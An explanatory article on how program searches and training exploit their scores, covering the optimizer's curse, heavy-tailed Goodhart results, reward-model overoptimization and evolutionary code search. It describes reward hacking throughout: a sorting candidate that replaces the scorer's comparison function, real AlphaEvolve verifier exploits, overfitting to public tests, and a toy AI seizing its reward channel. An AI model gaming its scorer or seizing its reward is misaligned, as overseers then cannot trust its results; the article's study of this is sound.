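# How program search exploits its score: gaming, rare failures and biased hypotheses

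## Searching for programs with a score

A program search generates candidate programs, gives each one a numerical score, and keeps or builds on those with the highest scores. Engineers use such searches to speed up software, and mathematicians use them to find objects that nobody has constructed by hand. Training a neural network is also a program search, because the network's weights define a program and training moves them in whatever direction improves the score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported that a search at Google DeepMind found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

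The score stands in for something the people running the search want but can only partly measure. A program can get a high score by interfering with the procedure that computes it. It can also do the task almost always but fail badly on an input that rarely comes up in testing, or pass every test but still favor one kind of answer on questions the tests don't cover. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

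### The parts of a search

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small search for programs that print grids of zeros and ones. Each grid should hold as many ones as possible, but no choice of three rows and three columns may have ones at all nine crossings.

The candidates are programs, and the first one printed a grid with very few ones. The base distribution is the distribution of candidates before any selection by score. Here it consists of whatever a language model writes when prompted to modify that first program. In the opening phase, the search used Gemini 2.0 Flash for 60 per cent of the requests and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, later replaced Sonnet.

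The scorer is the code, data, model or group of people that computes the score. Bhan and colleagues' scorer ran each candidate and collected two grids. If the first grid contained a forbidden block, it scored −1. Otherwise it scored its number of ones, doubled if that number equalled the record so far and quadrupled if it beat the record. The second grid could add up to half a point for containing fewer forbidden blocks than expected for its number of ones. The selection rule favoured high-scoring candidates as starting points for new ones and returned the top scorer at the end. The budget was 100 candidates per phase over three or more phases, and each grid size cost roughly $15 to $30. For three grid sizes, the search reached the known upper limit and so established the exact maximum number of ones, such as 116 for an 11 by 21 grid.

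Let S(p) be the score of a program p, and let the goal V(p) be how good p is in the judgment of the people who run the search. A search that compares N candidates returns the one with the largest S, but how good the result is for its users depends on that program's V. Selection strength is how far this process departs from the base distribution. One can measure it by N, or in bits as log₂ N, so keeping the best of 1,024 independent draws is 10 bits of selection.

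S and V differ even in this well-behaved case. A program that prints 116 ones earns 464 points for its first grid if the record stands at 115, and an identical program earns 232 one round later. This is harmless because the program that sets the final record still has the top score. Two of the seven programs that Bhan and colleagues printed in full show the difference more clearly, because they did little more than output a stored grid. The researchers wanted the grid, which anyone can check, so this did them no harm. The same program with the same score would be nearly worthless to someone who wanted a method for building grids of any size.

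### The same loop in three forms

The simplest program search is enumeration, which lists every program in order of length, runs each one, and keeps the best scorer. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. At 8 bits per character, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ strings of 40 characters. Some programs never halt, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance, so the search also needs a time limit. Enumeration matters mostly in theory, where its explicit base distribution is an advantage. The usual choice gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, which makes a program ten bits longer 1,024 times less likely before any scoring.

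Evolutionary search cuts the cost by making new candidates out of old ones that scored well. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced, pairs a language model that writes code with an automatic evaluator. AlphaEvolve is its successor. One turn of AlphaEvolve's loop goes as follows:

1. The system draws a parent program and a few other past programs from a database.
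2. It builds a prompt from them, usually with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The child and its scores go into the database.

FunSearch needed millions of samples from the model to evolve a function of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples and evolved programs of up to hundreds of lines. They considered around 100 hours of computing feasible for evaluating one candidate.

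The user supplies the evaluator, and this did not change when Google began to sell AlphaEvolve. The system became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the model ensemble, the database and the prompt builder as parts of the service, but makes the customer responsible for designing the evaluator. The evaluator determines what a high score means, so that meaning depends on the part of the system with the least shared engineering behind it.

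AlphaEvolve's code is closed, which prompted open alternatives such as *CodeEvolve* (2025). The most common open version is OpenEvolve. Its user writes an evaluation function that gives each program a combined score between 0 and 1, and according to *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026), programs with higher scores are more likely to be used in later prompts. OpenEvolve sorts programs into the cells of an archive by traits such as length and difference from other programs, and each cell holds one program. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which used OpenEvolve to find rules for managing a language model's working memory, states that a new program replaces the one in an occupied cell only if its score is strictly higher. A program with a mediocre score can therefore survive if it is unlike the others, but only the score determines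 which program a cell keeps.

A program search can involve more selection than the number of formal evaluations indicates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly ran AlphaEvolve in a mode where each candidate is a search procedure. The evaluator runs each procedure for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One request to the language model can then start a search through millions of objects that uses little compute. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) adds selection at another point by letting a persistent agent run its own experiments on a program between formal evaluations.

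Gradient training, the third form, generates no visible crowd of rivals. A network with weights θ is one program, and S(θ) might be minus its average error on the training examples. Each step computes the gradient of S, that is, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises S fastest, and moves a little way along it:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇S(θ_old)

where η is a small step size. The base distribution is the random draw of initial weights or, when developers adjust a network that already works, that network before the adjustment. The scorer is the training data together with the error measure, or else people or another model who rate the outputs. The budget is the number of steps and the data behind them. Since no list of N candidates exists, selection strength here has to mean distance from the base distribution, in bits.

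Georgiev and colleagues suggest why searching over programs works so well for mathematics. Many of the best objects can be written as short programs, while the countless mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search often cannot, so searching over programs favors simple objects before any are scored. This is a plausible explanation of their successes, but a preference for simple programs does not by itself separate good ones from bad ones.

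According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a better score can also come from a new algorithm, retuned constants, a recombination of ideas already in the language model, or overfitting to the evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of OpenEvolve and three other open systems on 16 tasks, ten of which came from programming contests with public and private tests. When they rescored 30 runs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they attempted. On one problem, OpenEvolve's rating on the private tests rose by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Thirty runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that S can rise while V falls.

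### A search that never misses the maximum

Real searches mix two sources of trouble: the score may be wrong, and the search may fail to find what scores best. Paul Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, removes the second. He imagines a box called Opt. It takes any program U that assigns a real number to each string of n bits, and it returns the string with the highest number,

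Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all x in {0,1}ⁿ,

for only n times the cost of running U once. With n = 100 that means the price of 100 evaluations, where brute force would need about 10³⁰. In the comments Wei Dai objected that no actual procedure could do this for every U, and Christiano agreed; the point is to take the box as given and ask what one could safely build with it. Strings of bits can encode programs, so Opt is a program search with the best possible selection rule. If it returns something bad, the fault lies in U.

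Christiano then describes a simple AI that needs two calls to Opt. Its designers first collect data from many sensors, one of which is a reward channel, a signal that tells the system how well it is doing. The first call finds a program M that predicts the data well. The second finds a policy π, a program that chooses actions, which obtains a high reward when it interacts with M. He leaves the details open, but if log-probability measures the quality of a prediction, the two scores are

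S₁(M) = sum over t of log M(observation t | everything before t)

S₂(π) = expected total reward when π acts and M supplies the consequences.

He offers this design as a benchmark and calls it unaligned, meaning it does not pursue what its designers want. If the time horizon is long and the reward channel is hard to influence, the policy may acquire influence over the world to secure its reward. In a summary in the comments, Rohin Shah says the most obvious problem is an attempt to seize the reward channel itself.

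The second call also depends on the first. S₁ measures how well a program predicts data that the sensors have already delivered. Two programs that make the same predictions for all of this data receive the same score, even if they predict different results for an action that nobody has tried. The program selected by the first call, M, becomes part of S₂, so a bias in M creates a flaw in S₂, and Opt will find the policy whose score increases most because of that flaw.

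Christiano wants a safe design that matches this benchmark with little extra compute, ideally with a proportional overhead that shrinks towards zero as models grow. That rules out methods that train a long series of agents with a separate call to Opt for each. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* also considers replacing the box with brute-force search, whose compute scales as 2ⁿ. Christiano expects the resulting AI, which is much slower, to be easier to match, though still not trivial.

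It is less certain whether lessons about Opt carry over to neural networks. Christiano thinks a single step of gradient training resembles generating a batch of options and picking the best, so he would be surprised if someone could make the first safe but not the second. He allows that the long sequence of steps may help, because the current model can take part in scoring its successor, which isn't possible in a single call to Opt.

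### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into the gap between a measure and a goal well before computer scientists did. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, restate the idea for anyone who optimizes. In their model a regulator cannot observe the goal and so admits only those states of the world where a proxy exceeds a threshold. In a program search the proxy is S, the goal is V, and the threshold is the lowest score that survives. They build on Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which separates four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can break:

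- Regressional: picking a high S also picks whatever separates S from V, such as luck in the draw of test cases.
- Extremal: very high values of S occur where the relation that held among ordinary programs no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises S by a route that does not pass through V.
- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal arranges for that goal to coincide with a high S.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable for any inexact measure. How much it inflates the score depends on how noisy the score is and how many candidates compete. Garrabrant argues that the causal kind does not arise when one chooses between algorithms by their results on test inputs, since the choice does not affect how an algorithm performs. His argument assumes that running a candidate does not change the test, which is safe for a formula on paper but less safe for a program that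 runs on the same machine as its scorer. One of his examples of the adversarial kind is a hypothesis that predicts well for a while in order to influence the world through its later predictions. This worry is behind the claim that some simple programs are malign.

### Three ways to sort badly

Suppose a purchasing office wants a routine that sorts bids by price, cheapest first. Each record holds a bidder's name and a price. A language model writes candidate routines, and the scorer runs the candidate on 1,000 random lists of ten bids. It checks that the output contains the same records as the input, and it calls a comparison function on every pair of neighbours to confirm that the first bid costs no more than the second. S is the share of lists that pass. V is a routine that correctly sorts every list the office will give it and favours no bidder except on price.

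One candidate runs in the same process as the scorer and replaces the comparison function with one that always returns "yes". It then returns each list unchanged. It gets a perfect score of 1 because the scorer counts 9,000 correct comparisons, even though the function no longer compares prices. This is gaming, which means scoring high through a flaw in the scorer instead of by doing the task. Georgiev and colleagues saw real cases with AlphaEvolve, for instance when a verifier checked a condition only at separate points, though it should have held everywhere.

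Another candidate sorts correctly unless the ten bids arrive in descending order of price, in which case it overwrites the cheapest bid with a copy of the next cheapest. If the prices all differ and every order is equally likely, this happens once in 10! = 3,628,800 lists on average. The scorer would detect the fault on such a list, but a test on 1,000 lists has only about a 1 in 3,600 chance of including one. An office that sorts a few lists a week might never notice the fault, but a national platform that sorts 40 million a day would lose the lowest bid about eleven times a day. This is a rare-instance failure, meaning bad behaviour on inputs so rare that it hardly affects the score.

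A third candidate sorts every list correctly and places a firm called Alder ahead of any other firm that bid the same price. The comparison function accepts equal prices in either order, so the program scores 1 on these lists and on any others. The score was never set up to measure the order of ties. If the office gives the contract to whichever bid tops the list, Alder wins whenever it ties for first place. The program is a biased hypothesis, a program that fits the scored record but leans systematically in one direction on some unscored or later questions. The lean may have an innocent cause, since a program that settles ties alphabetically would favour Alder over most rivals. If the lean instead serves a goal that some process inside the program pursues, the program is a malign hypothesis.

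The three programs respond differently to changes in the scorer. If the office runs the comparison in a separate process that candidates cannot touch, the first program's score collapses. Testing on billions of lists exposes the second program's fault, but its average score falls only to about 0.9999997, because the average gives a wrong list that loses a contract no more weight than any other wrong list. Neither change affects the third program's score. Someone has to think of ties and add a rule about them, and the existing score doesn't show that this rule is needed.

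The word "bias" has two older technical meanings that do not fit the third program. In statistics, an estimator's bias is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true value. The share of random lists that a fixed routine passes is an unbiased estimate of the share it would pass in the long run, whether the routine is fair or favours Alder. In machine learning, inductive bias is the preference a learner uses to choose between programs that fit the data equally well, such as an enumerator's preference for shorter code. Every learner needs one, and it may work for or against a biased hypothesis. An enumerator that returns the shortest program with a perfect score will reject the Alder routine if favouring Alder takes an extra line of code, but will select it if the shortest way to settle ties favours Alder.

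## Why the winning score overstates the program

Each of the three sorting routines had a fault that its score missed, but a winning score can mislead even when no candidate has such a fault. Suppose 1,000 routines each sort 90 per cent of all lists correctly, and the scorer tests each one on its own 100 random lists. Most will pass between 84 and 96. The highest-scoring routine will usually pass 98 or more, but it is no better than the others and will fail one list in ten when the office uses it.

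### The optimizer's curse

Write the score of a program as S = V + E, where V is its true value in the same units and E is the error of the measurement. Suppose E averages zero for every candidate, so that the scorer is unbiased about any program taken alone. Then, for any set of candidates,

mean(S of the winner) ≥ highest V among the candidates ≥ mean(V of the winner)

The left-hand inequality holds because the winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose score averages its V. The right-hand inequality holds because no candidate's V exceeds the highest V. So the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value, and the two averages are equal only if no other candidate ever outscores the best one. This is true whatever the distribution of the errors, and whether or not they are independent.

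James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, compares it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated an item's worth even if every bidder's estimate is unbiased. It adds that selection favours options whose estimates are uncertain. In its example, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five others are worth −$20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates is for one of the −$20 actions about nine times in ten, and that highest estimate averages close to $100.

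Some scoring error changes from run to run because it depends on which test cases came up. If the winner is tested again on independent cases, its new score will equal its true value on average, so the overstatement shows up as a drop. Other error depends on the program being scored and repeats on every run. For example, a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, may overrate long answers, and rerunning it on the same long answer gives the same inflated score.

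### How much of the score is luck

Suppose a program's true value V and the error E in its score are independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score S is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. V and E contribute equally to S, so a program with score s has an average true value of s/2. The winner's true value therefore averages about 2.3, and the other half of its score is luck. With a million candidates, the best score averages about 6.9 and the winner's true value about 3.4.

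The larger search still found a better program. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that, in a case like this, taking the highest measurement is still the best way to get a high true value. Only the forecast is wrong, because anyone who expects a true value of 6.9 will get half that.

The half comes from the equal variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal V and E:

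mean(V given S = s) = mean(V) + (s − mean(S)) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, the last factor is 1/10. The best of 1,000 scores then averages about 10, and its true value only about 1. The factor can also fall late in a search, when the surviving programs tend to be close in true value. Var(V) then shrinks while the test's noise, Var(E), stays the same, so luck accounts for more of each new record. An archive that keeps the top scorer in each cell, like OpenEvolve's, also preserves the luckiest measurements.

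Smith and Winkler propose starting with a prior belief about how good candidates are and how noisy the scores are, and marking down high scores accordingly, as the formula does. An objection on Arbital is that this assumes the prior and the estimated variances are right. A wide search will tend to find the candidates for which those assumptions are most wrong.

### The selection strength of best-of-n

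Best-of-n selection draws n independent candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. It is the only common search method whose selection strength has an exact formula. A candidate's rank u is the share of the base distribution that scores below it, so u is uniform between 0 and 1 before selection. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws could win and the other n − 1 must all rank lower.

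The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares this new distribution with the old one. It is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the new density divided by the old:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. With natural logarithms it gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Best-of-1,000 gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, and best-of-60,000 gives 10 nats. The simpler measure log₂ n is slightly too high, because the winner of n draws falls in the top 1/n of the base distribution only about 63 per cent of the time.

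Each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, which helps explain why gains are slow in large searches. KL is less useful for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they pointed out that a change to a model can increase the divergence without affecting the score.

### When the error has heavier tails

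In the normal case, more selection always brings a higher true value. That depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, keep the assumption that V and E are independent and prove a much worse result under three further conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential: for large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that a single error exceeds x. In other words, a very large sum nearly always comes from one very large term.
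- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of E. For some p > 1, the quantity tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the mean of V among programs with S ≥ t returns to the mean of V among all programs as the threshold t rises. A program that passes an extremely strict threshold is no better, on average, than one drawn at random. The theorem carries over to best-of-n because the winner of n draws is distributed like a random member of the top fraction q of the base distribution, where q is itself random and its average, 2/(n + 1), shrinks towards zero as n grows.

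The reason is that a high V helps a program pass much more under some error distributions than under others. If the error is standard normal and the threshold is 6, a program with V = 3 needs an error of 3 and a program with V = 0 needs an error of 6, which is about 1.4 million times less likely. Good programs are rare, but this advantage outweighs their rarity. If instead the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³ and the threshold is 100, the good program needs an error of 97 and the average one needs an error of 100, so the good program is only about 10 per cent more likely to pass. Average programs are so much more common that they make up nearly all of those that pass.

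To turn this into bounds, Kwa and colleagues split the range of V into four regions. Programs with very negative V need an even larger error to pass the threshold, so they contribute almost nothing. Across ordinary values of V, the tail of E is so flat that the threshold hardly changes the distribution of V. Programs that combine a fairly high V with a fairly high E are rare, because one enormous error is more likely than two moderately unusual values. Programs that pass mostly because of their V are even rarer, since V has the lighter tail.

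The table shows how large the effect is when V is standard normal. It compares a normal error with one drawn from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped distribution whose tail probability falls as 1/x³. Both errors have a variance of 3.

| Share of candidates kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
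| 1 in 100 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| 1 in a million | 2.47 | 0.03 |

Mild selection works slightly better with the heavy-tailed error. The best cut-off there is around the top 7 per cent, and stricter selection loses the gain. A developer who tested the scorer only on ordinary candidates would see little difference between the two columns.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also prove that stricter selection raises the average true value without limit when the tail of E falls fast enough and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. The tail falls fast enough if P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal error. This result also requires V and E to be independent.

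A limit on KL divergence from the base distribution does not protect against heavy-tailed scores. If the total probability of outcomes scoring above some very high t is raised to c/t, the mean score rises by about c or more. Yet the divergence goes to zero as t grows, because such outcomes were not very rare to begin with. So for any heavy-tailed score, the mean can be made arbitrarily high with almost no divergence from the base.

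Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have such tails. Scores from one, with 1.4 billion parameters, were roughly normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Scores from the other, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model but ambiguous on random tokens. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings and found none that scored high enough, given its rarity, to produce the effect. They conclude that both models are probably light-tailed, but acknowledge that they searched only a tiny fraction of possible strings. A score with a fixed maximum, such as a pass rate, cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but scores such as profit or speed-up have no obvious maximum.

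### Correlation among the winners

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same sum and examine how well S and V still correlate among the top fraction of candidates. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and strong Goodhart when it turns negative, making further selection harmful.

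When V and E are normal, the correlation falls towards zero, but very slowly. If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and E is exponential, the average V of the selected programs rises as selection gets stricter, then plateaus, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. Once the threshold is above 1, every program needs some positive error to pass, and the amount by which its error exceeds what it needed has the same distribution whatever its V. If E instead follows a power law, the average V rises and then drops sharply.

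El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case. If S and V have correlation ρ over all candidates, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 then justifies keeping about the top half, and one of 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the best of 1,000 would require a correlation of about 0.9999995. The rule is too strict for the normal case above, where V was still rising after a million candidates with a correlation of only 0.71. But it shows that a high correlation among ordinary programs is weak evidence about the winner, unless one also knows the tails.

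### When the error depends on the program's value

The theorems so far assume that E is independent of V. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online post on the same heavy-tail result, explains this choice by saying that earlier work had already shown how pursuing one goal can damage another, and that the more interesting point was that selection can fail even when error and value are unrelated. Independence also means that the limit is the ordinary average of V and not something worse.

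If the error depends on V, the limit can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of what they call infinite Goodhart. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is thickest for very bad programs. Extreme scores then come mostly from those programs, and the winner's expected true value goes to minus infinity.

The good result for light tails can also fail when the error E depends on the true value V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and E is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for programs with V between −1 and 1 but exactly zero for all others. The scorer is therefore unbiased at every value of V and has no heavy tail. A program outside the middle band can score 10 only if its V is 10, which practically never happens, so nearly all programs that score 10 come from the band. Very strict selection cannot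 push the expected true value past 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the normal tail of E favours programs at the upper edge of the band.

Such dependence is plausible in program search because a scorer's designers usually know what ordinary good solutions look like and check those well. The scorer's largest errors may therefore occur on unusual programs that do the task poorly.

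### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true value changes with selection. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then selected answers by their proxy score, which corresponds to S here, and looked up their gold score, which corresponds to V.

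Gold scores first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The fall in true value rules out the simple normal model, in which true value always rises with the score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value depend on each other in proxy models, since the open models they measured looked light-tailed, but they acknowledge that the proxies in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails.

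These were GPT-3-era models, and later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic fit. So the decline does not require an explicit score from a separate model.

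The other extension concerns data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. For M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, they prove that the gain in true value is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true values and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what any selection of strength K can achieve, even with a perfect score. For comparison, a perfect best-of-1,000 gains 3.24σ, close to the bound of 3.44σ. The second term follows from a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data reveals nothing about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed that of the best relevant answer among those 2M.

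Aouad and colleagues tested the law with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, rather than people. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It implies that once data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. It also suggests that K should grow no faster than ln(pM), because stronger selection mostly adds error.

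### Evolved programs on fresh data

Few papers on program search report both the score used for selection and a later score on fresh data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, in this case to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind team used AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 probe designs, starting from a standard one, and scored each by its weighted error on validation data.

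The search reduced test error from 3.53 per cent for the standard design to 2.53 per cent for the final evolved one, but the test gains were smaller than the team had expected from the validation curve. Kramár and colleagues think the large early improvement came partly from "climbing randomness". A probe's error depends on its random starting weights, so a design that happened to get good ones looked like a better design. They responded by having the evaluator train each design from several starting points. Some of the shortfall may also have come from the test data, which differed in kind from the validation data and included, for example, prompts close to a million tokens long.

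The same study measured the effect of selecting among random starts alone. For each design, the team trained 100 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Its test loss was lower than the median probe's by 0.008 on average, though the median difference was only 0.003. Changing the design mattered far more, with a difference of 0.039 between the best and simplest designs. The probe that did best on the test data was often much better than the one chosen by validation, but the best of 100 test results is itself subject to the optimizer's curse.

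The effect is larger where each evaluation is expensive and therefore small. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined searches for scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. The searches compared scaffolds on problems from a 2024 school mathematics contest, with about 100 answers per scaffold, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 contest. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 per cent for every search method, but by only about 5 per cent for a hand-designed scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

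The optimizer's curse can roughly account for the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the noise in a scaffold's accuracy to a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent takes more than 60 answers per question. With the usual three answers, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 per cent, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 per cent better than it is. When the researchers rescored the winners with ten answers per question, the validation accuracies fell, and plain sampling's apparent lead over the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve disappeared.

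They recommend an evaluation cascade, which scores all candidates using little compute, then retests the top 20 per cent with more repetitions. This takes about half as much compute as testing every candidate thoroughly. With the cascade, plain sampling found a scaffold that beat every scaffold chosen without the cascade and did about as well as a hand-designed vote over ten answers.

### Comparing one winner with another

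A top score also depends on how many candidates the search tried, which matters when people rank search methods by their best results. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps for each method on each task. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task of planning how to send data to many destinations cheaply, EvoX ranked last with one run and first with 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second to last. Ranking methods by one run each, which is common in the field, can therefore put the wrong one first even when every score is accurate.

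One task, scheduling database transactions, also had a noisy scorer because each evaluation drew a new random workload. Oved and colleagues retested each run's best program to remove that noise. Some runs had found an exploit that raised the top score more than fourfold, and retesting could not remove its effect.

The number of candidates is a poor measure of effort. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, went back to these 600 runs and counted the tokens that the language model read and wrote. One step of evolution used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs. One independent sample, drawn from the task description alone, used about 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution roughly six times as many tokens.

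After the researchers removed programs that exploited a scorer, evolution beat independent sampling at equal token cost by 5 per cent or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. On the other three, all from a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle, evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent. Gideoni and colleagues had found something similar on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, where independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A variant that showed the model some of its earlier working programs, without choosing them by score, matched or beat it on six.

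Where plain sampling comes this close to evolution, it has the further advantage that the best-of-n formula gives its selection strength, because n is known. No such formula exists for an evolutionary run. It is not yet clear how often sampling comes this close. The token comparison is somewhat biased towards sampling, because sampling's scores had nearly stopped rising at the largest budget and evolution's had not. In the first set of runs, which used gpt-5-mini, evolution's average lead at equal token cost was 7 per cent over five tasks. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with gemini-2.5-flash, the average lead was 30 per cent, and on Cloudcast it was more than 50 per cent.

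## How programs exploit the scoring procedure

Retesting on fresh cases shows when a program scored well by luck, but a program that exploits a flaw in the scorer usually gets the same high score again. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this kind of exploitation reward hacking or cheating.

### When a score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. They work with reinforcement learning, where the candidates are policies, or rules for choosing actions, and the score is a policy's expected total reward. Applied to programs, their definition calls a score S and a goal V hackable on a set of programs if the set contains two programs p and q such that

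S(p) < S(q) and V(p) > V(q)

Replacing p with q then raises the score and lowers the goal. An unhackable score may give two programs the same number when one is better, but it never ranks the worse one higher. Here are three programs with their true values and two possible scores:

| Program | Goal V | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 7 |

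The first score ties A with B and is unhackable. The second ranks C above B, so it is hackable even though A, the best program, also has the highest score. A search that finds A will keep it, but a search that has found only B and C will keep C, even though B is better.

A score can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a clean kitchen is never worth more than either of the other rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, for a reward to be unhackable, the details it omits must not matter more in total than any single detail it includes.

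This tolerance disappears when programs may act at random. Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability. They prove that a reward is unhackable on this set only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two is constant. For example, under the first score in the table, a program that runs A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1 has an average value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 and an average score of 9.5. Program B scores 10 but is worth only 2, so replacing the mixture with B raises the score and lowers the value. Policies that must draw afresh at every step cannot mix programs in this way, but the same result holds for them, with a longer proof.

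Skalse and colleagues prove that for any goal and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable score that is neither constant nor a copy of the goal's ranking. In the example, suppose programs can mix A and C only in steps of one tenth. If A scores 10 and C scores 5, the score stays unhackable as long as B scores from 7 to 8. With steps of one hundredth, the range shrinks to between 7.45 and 7.55, and if programs can mix A and C in any proportion, B must score exactly 7.5.

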